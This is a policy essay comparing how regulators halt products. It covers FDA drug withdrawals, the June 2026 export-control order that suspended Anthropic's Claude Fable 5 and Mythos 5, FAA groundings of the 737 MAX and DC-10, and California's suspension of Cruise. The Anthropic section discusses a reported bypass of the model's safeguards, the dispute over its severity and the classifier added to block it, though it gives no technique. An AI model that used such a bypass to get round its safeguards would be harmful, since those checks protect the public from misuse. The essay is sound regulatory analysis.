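On 3 February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious condition go on sale because of its effect on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Makena's first trial had found fewer deliveries before 37 weeks. It did not show fewer deaths or illnesses among the babies, and was not designed to.

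The confirmatory trial was nearly four times as large. According to BioPharma Dive, it reported in 2019 and found no significant effect on premature birth or the babies' health. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena. The company asked for a hearing nine days later, but the FDA took ten months to grant one and another fourteen to hold it. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes a year of preparation that included disputes over documents. At the hearing, outside advisers voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit, and 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale during another study.

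The FDA issued its final decision to withdraw Makena on 6 April 2023, thirty months after proposing the withdrawal. The decision took effect that day, and the FDA refused the company a wind-down period (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). The FDA acknowledged that supplies already distributed were still in circulation.

Most of the thirty months went on arranging the hearing and disputing what followed from a trial result that neither side contested. The burden of proof was too light to explain the delay, because the law required only that the follow-up trial had failed to confirm Makena's benefit, and the company agreed that it had. Uncertainty about whether the drug works was therefore enough for withdrawal. One adviser, Dr Ellenberg, said that after the two trials "We just don't know", and Witten records others who thought much the same.

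### A faster procedure, for some drugs

Congress shortened the process for withdrawing accelerated approvals in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the company gets an explanation and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and it can appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has already considered the matter.

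The FDA first used these steps against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose follow-up trial had missed its main goal and appeared to show worse survival. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, counted 231 days from proposal to decision. Makena's withdrawal took much longer, but Avastin's approval for breast cancer was withdrawn in 2011 after only eleven months under the old rules. The 231 days also exclude an advisory meeting held ten months before the proposal. The company last met with the FDA on day 87, so the agency spent most of the period reaching and writing its decision. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's cancer chief, said that even the new process took more than 60 meetings, as reported in Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

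Drugs with ordinary approval still go through the older procedure. The current test case is Tavneos, a treatment for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which the FDA proposed withdrawing in April 2026. In FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, the drug centre alleges that study staff manipulated the results of the main trial, and concludes that nobody has validly shown that the drug works. The agency has also linked the drug to 76 cases of liver injury, including eight deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug*. Amgen, which owns Tavneos, maintains that the drug is effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Tavneos stays on the market until Amgen removes it or the commissioner orders its removal.

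A dispute over withdrawing a medicine can last for years. In October 2016, the FDA proposed to withdraw a generic version of the stimulant methylphenidate, and the manufacturer promptly asked for a hearing. Craven reported in August 2026 that the FDA had just granted one.

### Why most recalls are voluntary

The FDA can order recalls of medical devices and some other products, but Congress has given it no general power to do so for ordinary medicines. It therefore usually depends on the manufacturer to take back stock that pharmacies already hold. If the company refuses the FDA's request, the agency has to seek a court order or have the goods seized.

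Companies mostly agree to recalls, partly because the FDA can publish a warning and patients can sue a firm that knowingly leaves a defective product on sale. Many recalls also cover only a bad batch, so the company loses some stock but can keep selling the product. In 2026, for instance, Fresenius Kabi recalled vials of its medicine Tyenne after its own investigation found glass particles in them.

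The FDA also typically asked or cajoled companies to remove whole products themselves, because formal withdrawal was so laborious, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. Fortune (2023) called Makena the first drug with accelerated approval that the agency had formally forced off the market. Tobolowsky and Butler count Avastin as an earlier case, probably because they include drugs that lost approval for only one use. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

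Regulators find it harder to persuade a company to withdraw a valuable product. Amgen refused a request to withdraw Tavneos in January 2026, as BioSpace's *Amgen continues to defend Tavneos as global regulatory pressure mounts* (2026) reported. Amgen (2026) later announced third-quarter sales of $105 million for the drug, or about $1.1 million a day. A company loses money while its drug awaits approval, so it has good reason to answer the FDA's questions quickly, but once the drug is approved, the company earns money for as long as a dispute over withdrawal continues. By then, doctors and patients also rely on the drug, and some will testify for it, as they did for Makena.

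All this lets the regulator refuse a medicine quickly and with little effort. Refusal may harm patients who would have benefited, but most of them never learn that the medicine could have helped them.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, considers whether frontier models should need a similar approval. They find that the comparison fits badly in several places. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, and those harms can spread well beyond the user. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites them, is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, but lists groundwork that officials should do before applying it to frontier models.

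The FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. Software that flags possible strokes on a brain scan has one stated job, so the FDA can check how often it gets the answer right. Drugs are also approved for specific uses. Makena's approval covered women pregnant with one baby who had previously given birth prematurely, and every vote at the hearing concerned that group. Doctors can prescribe drugs for other purposes, but the regulator can still use the approved purpose to decide what to test. A general AI model has no single stated job, so an AI regulator could list forbidden outcomes instead, as Amodei's proposal does with its four dangers. The developer would then have to show that a model will not help with a cyberattack however anyone phrases the request, which is much harder than showing that a drug lowers blood pressure.

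A drug also keeps the same composition. When the FDA withdrew Makena, it withdrew the generic versions as well because they contained the same active ingredient. An AI developer may change a model's weights, safeguards or connected tools every few weeks, and customers can retrain the model themselves. Requiring new approval for every change would delay security fixes, but if no changes needed approval, the approved version would soon no longer be the one in use. Regulators could set a threshold for how much change triggers a new review, but they have no equivalent of a chemical test to determine whether two models are the same.

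Measurement may be the most serious difficulty. Researchers could count premature births, and their first trial still gave a misleading answer. Tests of dangerous capabilities resemble the early measures used in accelerated approval because they stand in for the harm itself, but no one can run a trial to confirm that they predict a catastrophe. A regulator could check its tests against reports of smaller incidents. Those reports would come only after release, when the drug cases suggest that it would struggle to act on them quickly. Although a hosted model would be easier to recall than a drug, the company would have the same financial reason to ask for a hearing.

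The clinical hold would probably suit AI better than drug approval would, because it requires neither a defined use nor proof of benefit. Under an AI version, a developer would file its test results and safeguards before using a new frontier model internally, then wait 30 days. If the filing left out hacking tests, officials could put the model on hold and specify what was missing. The developer would get written reasons and a deadline, neither of which OpenAI had with GPT-5.6. Officials would still need a way to judge what the developer submitted. Drug reviewers can compare a proposed dose with the dose that harmed animals, but there is no agreed equivalent for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

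## Suspending a model already in use: the June 2026 export-control order

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a letter to get two of Anthropic's AI models switched off in one evening, whereas the FDA needed thirty months to get the drug Makena off the market. The department acted under export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals and which has no test for whether an AI model is safe.

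### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. Amodei had several calls with senior officials, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

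At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one. Lutnick cited his legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

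The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as it told customers that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. De Mooy gives 19 days, counting up to Fable's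 return.

### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said the bypass could make a "cyber weapon" operable. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and that they turned to export controls as a last resort after it refused.

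Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two weeks of testing, it said every model it had tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

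Commerce has not published a technical case to counter this. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says researchers from that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

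Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a hostile expert might have got further by building on their method. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so officials had reason to take any weakness in those safeguards seriously. Still, the public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view that this weakness was small.

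The dispute over whether Anthropic refused to act may be narrower than it looks. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, which matches part of Sacks's account. Fortune's source says only that the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts can be true if officials asked for a withdrawal without saying why. Sacks's charge that Anthropic would not repair the fault has less support, since the company did repair it during the shutdown, though by then it had little choice.

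The government's motive is also disputed. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. That encouraged suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic, which the Defense Department had already named a supply-chain risk.

### How an is-informed letter works

BIS normally controls exports through published rules that list the goods, software and technology covered, and exporters look up whether they need a licence. It can also send an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company privately and without public consultation. Kessler told the committee that such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments review ordinary licence applications.

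Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They often come before a public rule and usually concern dealings with specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries. BIS names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and the countries in two further groups. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to China would fail because a Chinese agency might use Fable through an account in Canada. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026)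 accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

The second provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". It lets Commerce impose interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that they need a licence, so Congress did expect letters like this one. But in the text FindLaw reproduces, the power extends only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that identification process includes a public comment period.

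In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required public and interagency process before treating the two models as an emerging technology. If he had not, this second ground looks weak, because Commerce has to identify the technology before it can use the shortcut Congress allowed for imposing the control.

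### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even a valid licence requirement applies only if the company exports something, but an export can happen without anything crossing a border. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a firm in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a visiting engineer from India, it has exported them to India.

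Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. Whether a customer's use of Fable counts as either depends on what the customer receives.

The weights are the easiest case for export control, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would apply to foreign employees who handle them but not to ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

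The Biden administration had put certain model weights on the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the entry until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The model's outputs are a harder case. The export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. Commerce would then have to specify which controlled items it meant, and Lutnick did not. Most of Fable's outputs have nothing to do with hacking, so banning all foreign use to stop a few kinds of answer makes sense only if the safeguards fail to block those answers. The two sides disagree about whether they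 fail.

The order stopped access to the model, meaning the ability to send it a request and get a reply, and this is where the law looks least favourable to Commerce. A Fable customer is in much the same position as someone using accounting software over the internet, who gets results but never receives the program. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

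Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares using Fable with receiving object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. A company can give object code to a foreign person in the United States without making a deemed export. Fable's users get less than that, since they never hold the program in any form. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

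Commerce's best reply rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If a rival can build something close to a model by using it enough, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The *Review* answers that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exempt object code.

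That answer is a strong reading of the rules. Distillation is a more serious worry for policy, because a rival wants the model's abilities and does not need its exact weights. But distillation takes a massive number of questions, so it would justify controlling bulk use. It gives little reason to require a licence for a teacher in Canada who wants help with a lesson plan.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. The bill doesn't prove that, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

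A later BIS rule also supports this reading. In November 2026 the bureau set out to control Chinese companies' use of rented computing power in third countries by requiring a licence for the chips. The requirement applies where the exporter knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because it covers the chips, it works even if the rental itself is not an export.

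The exemption for software that is already widely disseminated would give Anthropic a less convincing defence, though the *Review* calls it plausible. Anthropic would struggle to combine this defence with the cloud software argument, because if customers never receive the model, the company has hardly disseminated it.

The sanctions law might not have served the government any better. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the law protects "informational materials", which might include Fable's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Commerce therefore probably chose the best tool it had. Still, under the current text, the argument that ordinary use of Fable is an export looks weak. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, partly on that ground.

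### The terms of return

Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence and did not say what would earn one. By 26 June he had found "appropriate safeguards" for the approved Mythos users and "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In the letter of 30 June he listed three commitments from Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports:

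- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic describes no change to the underlying model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When this happens, Fable's users see a notice and an older model answers instead.

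Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. None of these commitments fixes a fault in Fable. Executive Order 14409 had made early access voluntary ten days before the shutdown, but Anthropic was now offering it in a settlement with the department that had shut down its best product. The company might have agreed anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

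Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The first condition is vague and could cover a new bypass, which Anthropic expects someone to find eventually. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

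### The order as a stop power

| Part | The June order |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, without formal sign-off from other departments |
| Trigger | An unacceptable risk of use by certain foreign military-intelligence services |
| Standard of proof | None stated, and no published evidence |
| Scope | Two named models and every foreign person in the world |
| Speed | Immediate, with a reported 90 minutes to comply |
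| Duration | Until further notice; in the event, 18 days |
| Review | No formal hearing; negotiation with the department that issued the order |
| Conditions for return | A licence, on criteria that Lutnick did not state |

The order's one clear strength is its speed, but its scope fits the danger poorly. If the bypass turned Fable into a weapon, American criminals could use it as easily as foreign ones, and Lutnick's letter left Americans free to do so. If he was worried about Chinese intelligence, Anthropic already prohibited use from inside China, although a determined agency could evade that ban. The shutdown protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality.

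A developer that builds reliable nationality checks could keep its American customers through a similar future order and lose only the foreign ones. Developers now have a commercial reason to build these checks, and if they do, an order with the same wording would stop much less of a model's use.

When the FDA puts a clinical hold on a drug trial, it must explain the hold within 30 days and review the company's response by a set deadline. The June order ended in less than 30 days, so the comparison partly favours Commerce. But Anthropic had no assurance that it would get an explanation or that its response would be reviewed by a deadline. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its statement that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

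### Who paid for the shutdown

Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Businesses that had built it into their own products got no warning from the government and had no part in the talks. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that many contracts have a gap where an 18-day suspension is concerned. It is much longer than the brief outages for which providers give credits, and perhaps too short to let a customer cancel. The lawyers advise customers to arrange a substitute model and to settle in advance who bears the loss if the government intervenes again.

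The order cut off Glasswing partners' access to Mythos, which they were using to find software flaws before attackers did. The approved US organisations regained access after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for foreign partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. If an adversary had a comparable model in those weeks, the order weakened the organisations best placed to defend against it.

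Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict US controls eventually push foreign buyers to other suppliers and prompt other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. After June, a European hospital choosing an AI supplier had to consider that Washington could cut off an American one overnight.

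### Whether speed justified it

Somebody with a working bypass may need only hours to use it, so a procedure that takes months would end far too late. A public consultation would also reveal that the bypass existed. Nobody can undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid, but officials who halt a hosted model for a few days on thin evidence can correct the mistake fairly easily if they are wrong. Fable returned the day after Lutnick lifted the controls.

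This argument is stronger for the first few days than afterwards. Anthropic claimed on the first evening that other public models could do the same things. Government engineers could probably have checked that claim within days, and if it was true, the halt was preventing very little. If a halt prevented only a tenth of the expected loss because attackers could get most of the same help elsewhere, the 1% threshold in the earlier example would rise to 10%.

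Some of the 18 days were spent training and testing the new classifier, which was relevant to the danger. The two sides also negotiated over future models, and the June emergency does not easily justify keeping Fable suspended for that purpose. How much time went to each is not public. Requiring a written finding within, say, a week would have forced officials to defend the order with evidence or lift it.

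Reinsch also doubts the repair, because he thinks technology companies always believe they can fix such problems and no fix is ever permanent. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that probably no AI model can resist every attempt to bypass its safeguards. If so, a government that suspends a model for any bypass will be suspending models constantly. To use this power sensibly, it needs a way to rank bypasses by severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft one, which would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure.

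### Later use of the tool

No second letter of this kind against an AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that BIS has held back, because it sends these letters privately and recipients may prefer not to disclose them.

The letter can also put pressure on other developers, even if the government never sends another. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the officially voluntary path in the June executive order. His answer is the most direct public support for the Center for American Progress's claim that companies that decline to follow that path have something to fear.

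The November rule on chips gives BIS a further power to send is-informed letters, covering equipment for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule does not cover AI models as such, but it could make it harder for a Chinese company to run an open-weight model at scale in a rented data centre abroad. A letter to the model's developer could not do that once the weights were public.

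## How aircraft are grounded and driverless cars suspended

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of one model as quickly as the Commerce Department stopped Fable. It acts under statutes that Congress wrote for safety, so airlines and manufacturers know in advance what the FAA must find before it acts and where they can appeal.

### Three ways to stop an aircraft

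The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires owners of a type of aircraft to inspect it, repair it or change how they operate it. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Many directives let owners keep flying before the work is finished, but some forbid it.

If there is no time for that, the FAA can issue an emergency order. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* requires only that the agency's head be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and needs immediate action. The order can take effect without notice or a hearing, but the FAA must state the facts behind it and immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

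The FAA can also suspend a certificate, such as a pilot's licence or the approval of an aircraft's design. Normally it must first give its reasons and let the holder answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact. An appeal puts the suspension on hold unless the FAA declares an emergency. Under the U.S. Code, the holder then has 48 hours to challenge the declaration, and the board has five days to rule on that challenge and 60 days to decide the whole appeal.

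Those deadlines are much tighter than anything Makena's manufacturer or Anthropic faced, but they have not always helped the people appealing. Congress added the five-day review in April 2000, and AVweb found that, six months later, none of the first 24 applicants had won a stay.

### The estimate after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if this happened again. The agency had already decided that the permanent fix was to redesign MCAS.

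In December FAA engineers estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years, even with the new instructions to pilots, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

The decision looks less reckless when the risk is calculated for just those few months. The 15 crashes were projected for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Spread evenly over 30 years, they amount to one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. The fleet had reached only 387 by March 2019, and at that size would have accumulated about 260 years of service in eight months. The chance of another crash before the repair was therefore about 3%, or somewhat more if the fleet took a long time to reach 4,800.

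That figure depends on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the true number was one in ten and the risk rose in proportion, the chance was about one in four. There was evidence that more than one pilot in 100 would fail. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

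A review board in Seattle saw the estimate, but the committee could not establish which senior FAA leaders had seen it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he did not know the details. Congress later ordered an outside study of the method, according to the National Academies. A separate FAA draft from February 2019 found that MCAS complied with every regulation.

### Who grounded the 737 MAX, and when

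On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from two crashes of the model to 346. The next morning China's regulator ordered its airlines to ground the aircraft by that evening, according to ch-aviation (2019). Europe grounded it on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

| Regulator | Order took effect | Hours after the crash | Reason |
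|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March, 18:00 in Beijing | 28 | Both aircraft were new and crashed during take-off |
| European Union | 12 March, 19:00 UTC | 61 | A similar cause could not be ruled out |
| United States | 13 March, 15:00 in Washington | 85 | Wreckage and satellite data suggested a possible shared cause |

China's regulator claimed only "some degree of similarity" between the crashes, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also acknowledged how little it knew, explaining in its *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019) that it had suspended flights "pending the availability of more information". About three hours after the European order took effect, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

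The FAA changed its mind the next day, after Boeing called with new evidence. Satellite tracking showed that the two aircraft had moved in similar ways, and a part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps had been retracted, which MCAS needed to activate. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), still cited only similarities that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". Aircraft already in the air could complete their flights but not take off again. The order had no end date, and anyone with a substantial interest in it had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review.

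For the first two days, China and Europe wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe. The FAA took this position even though its own estimate of future crashes gave it better reason than most foreign regulators had to suspect the design.

National interest may have affected when regulators acted. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* noted the FAA's reluctance to act against a major American manufacturer. But FlightGlobal observed that people could at first attribute China's decision to politics too. Either way, passengers were safer because several regulators could act independently. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, so a foreign regulator with power over its own market might provide a similar check.

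### What had to change before the aircraft returned

The grounding lasted 20 months. In August 2020 the FAA published the repairs it proposed to require and invited comments. It approved Boeing's revised design on 17 November and lifted the emergency order the next day. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) sets out these steps. A new directive replaced the order and allowed an existing US aircraft to fly again only once its owner had finished the required work.

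The FAA's directive on the 737 MAX (2020) required new flight-control and display software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test, revised instructions for crews and a test flight of each aircraft. Pilots also needed new training. These requirements all concerned whether the aircraft was safe to fly, whereas Lutnick's terms for Fable included cooperation on Anthropic's future models.

The long halt also exposed faults unrelated to the crashes. Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks and other interior spaces of about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected, according to the House committee. Wires in about 12 places were too close together, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them as they were. If regulators had required only a repair to MCAS, the aircraft would have returned to service sooner, with some of these faults uncorrected.

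Other countries decided for themselves when the aircraft could fly again. Europe cleared it in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

### A shorter grounding in 1979 and another in 2024

On 25 May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it left Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections and let aircraft that passed return to service. Mechanics kept finding cracks in the engine mountings, and on 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's design approval. It restored the approval about five weeks later, on 13 July. Investigators traced the damage to a shortcut in which mechanics used a forklift to remove the engine and its mounting together. Airlines could stop using the shortcut and inspect for cracks without waiting for a new design.

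European regulators let their own DC-10s fly again in June, but the FAA barred those aircraft from the United States until July. A US appeals court held in 1981 that this ban violated the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, which generally requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates. When the FAA lifted its order grounding the 737 MAX in 2020, it cited the same part of the treaty as its basis for dealing with foreign aircraft that lacked an equivalent repair.

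In the third case, in January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel. Investigators later found that the bolts meant to hold the Alaska panel in place had been missing. Eighteen days after the grounding, the FAA had studied data from 40 inspections and approved a procedure for checking the panels, and it let each aircraft that passed return to service. The controls on Fable also lasted 18 days.

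One grounding lasted 18 days and the other 20 months mostly because the repairs differed. A mechanic can see whether a bolt is missing, but to show that new flight software was safe, Boeing had to redesign it, test it against failures and retrain pilots. Most faults in an AI model are more like the software fault, and nobody can inspect the weights for the equivalent of a missing bolt.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

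Driverless cars are closer to frontier models than aircraft are, because an AI system makes the decisions and the company can change its behaviour with a software update. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

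Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, finding that the cars were unsafe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company could still test cars with a human safety driver.

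Cruise disputed the DMV's account of the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. The firm found no deliberate plan to deceive officials, but it did find that Cruise employees who knew about the dragging had failed to point it out. Officials therefore had good reason to stop trusting the company, whichever account of the meeting is right.

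That second finding made the DMV's case much stronger. One bad crash is weak evidence about how often a fleet will injure people, especially when a human driver caused the first impact. Officials did not need to estimate that rate to find that Cruise had left out the most important part of what happened. A similar rule could help with frontier AI, where the probability of a disaster is hard to estimate. If a developer hid a failed safety test, officials could suspend its model for the concealment while they investigated the danger. California's SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is a fine.

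Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Its chief executive resigned the same month. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. It never regained its California driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

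Repairing Cruise's software took weeks, but the loss of trust lasted more than a year. The fines were small for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permission to operate, and then General Motors' support, hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

### Recalls that leave the cars on the road

Later cases have been milder. Zoox, owned by Amazon, paused its driverless service after a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025 and recalled 270 vehicles to update their software. In May, Waymo, Google's sister company, recalled about 1,200 cars whose software could let them hit gates and chains, though it had already installed the repair. Such a recall puts the fault and the repair on the public record but does not necessarily take any cars off the road.

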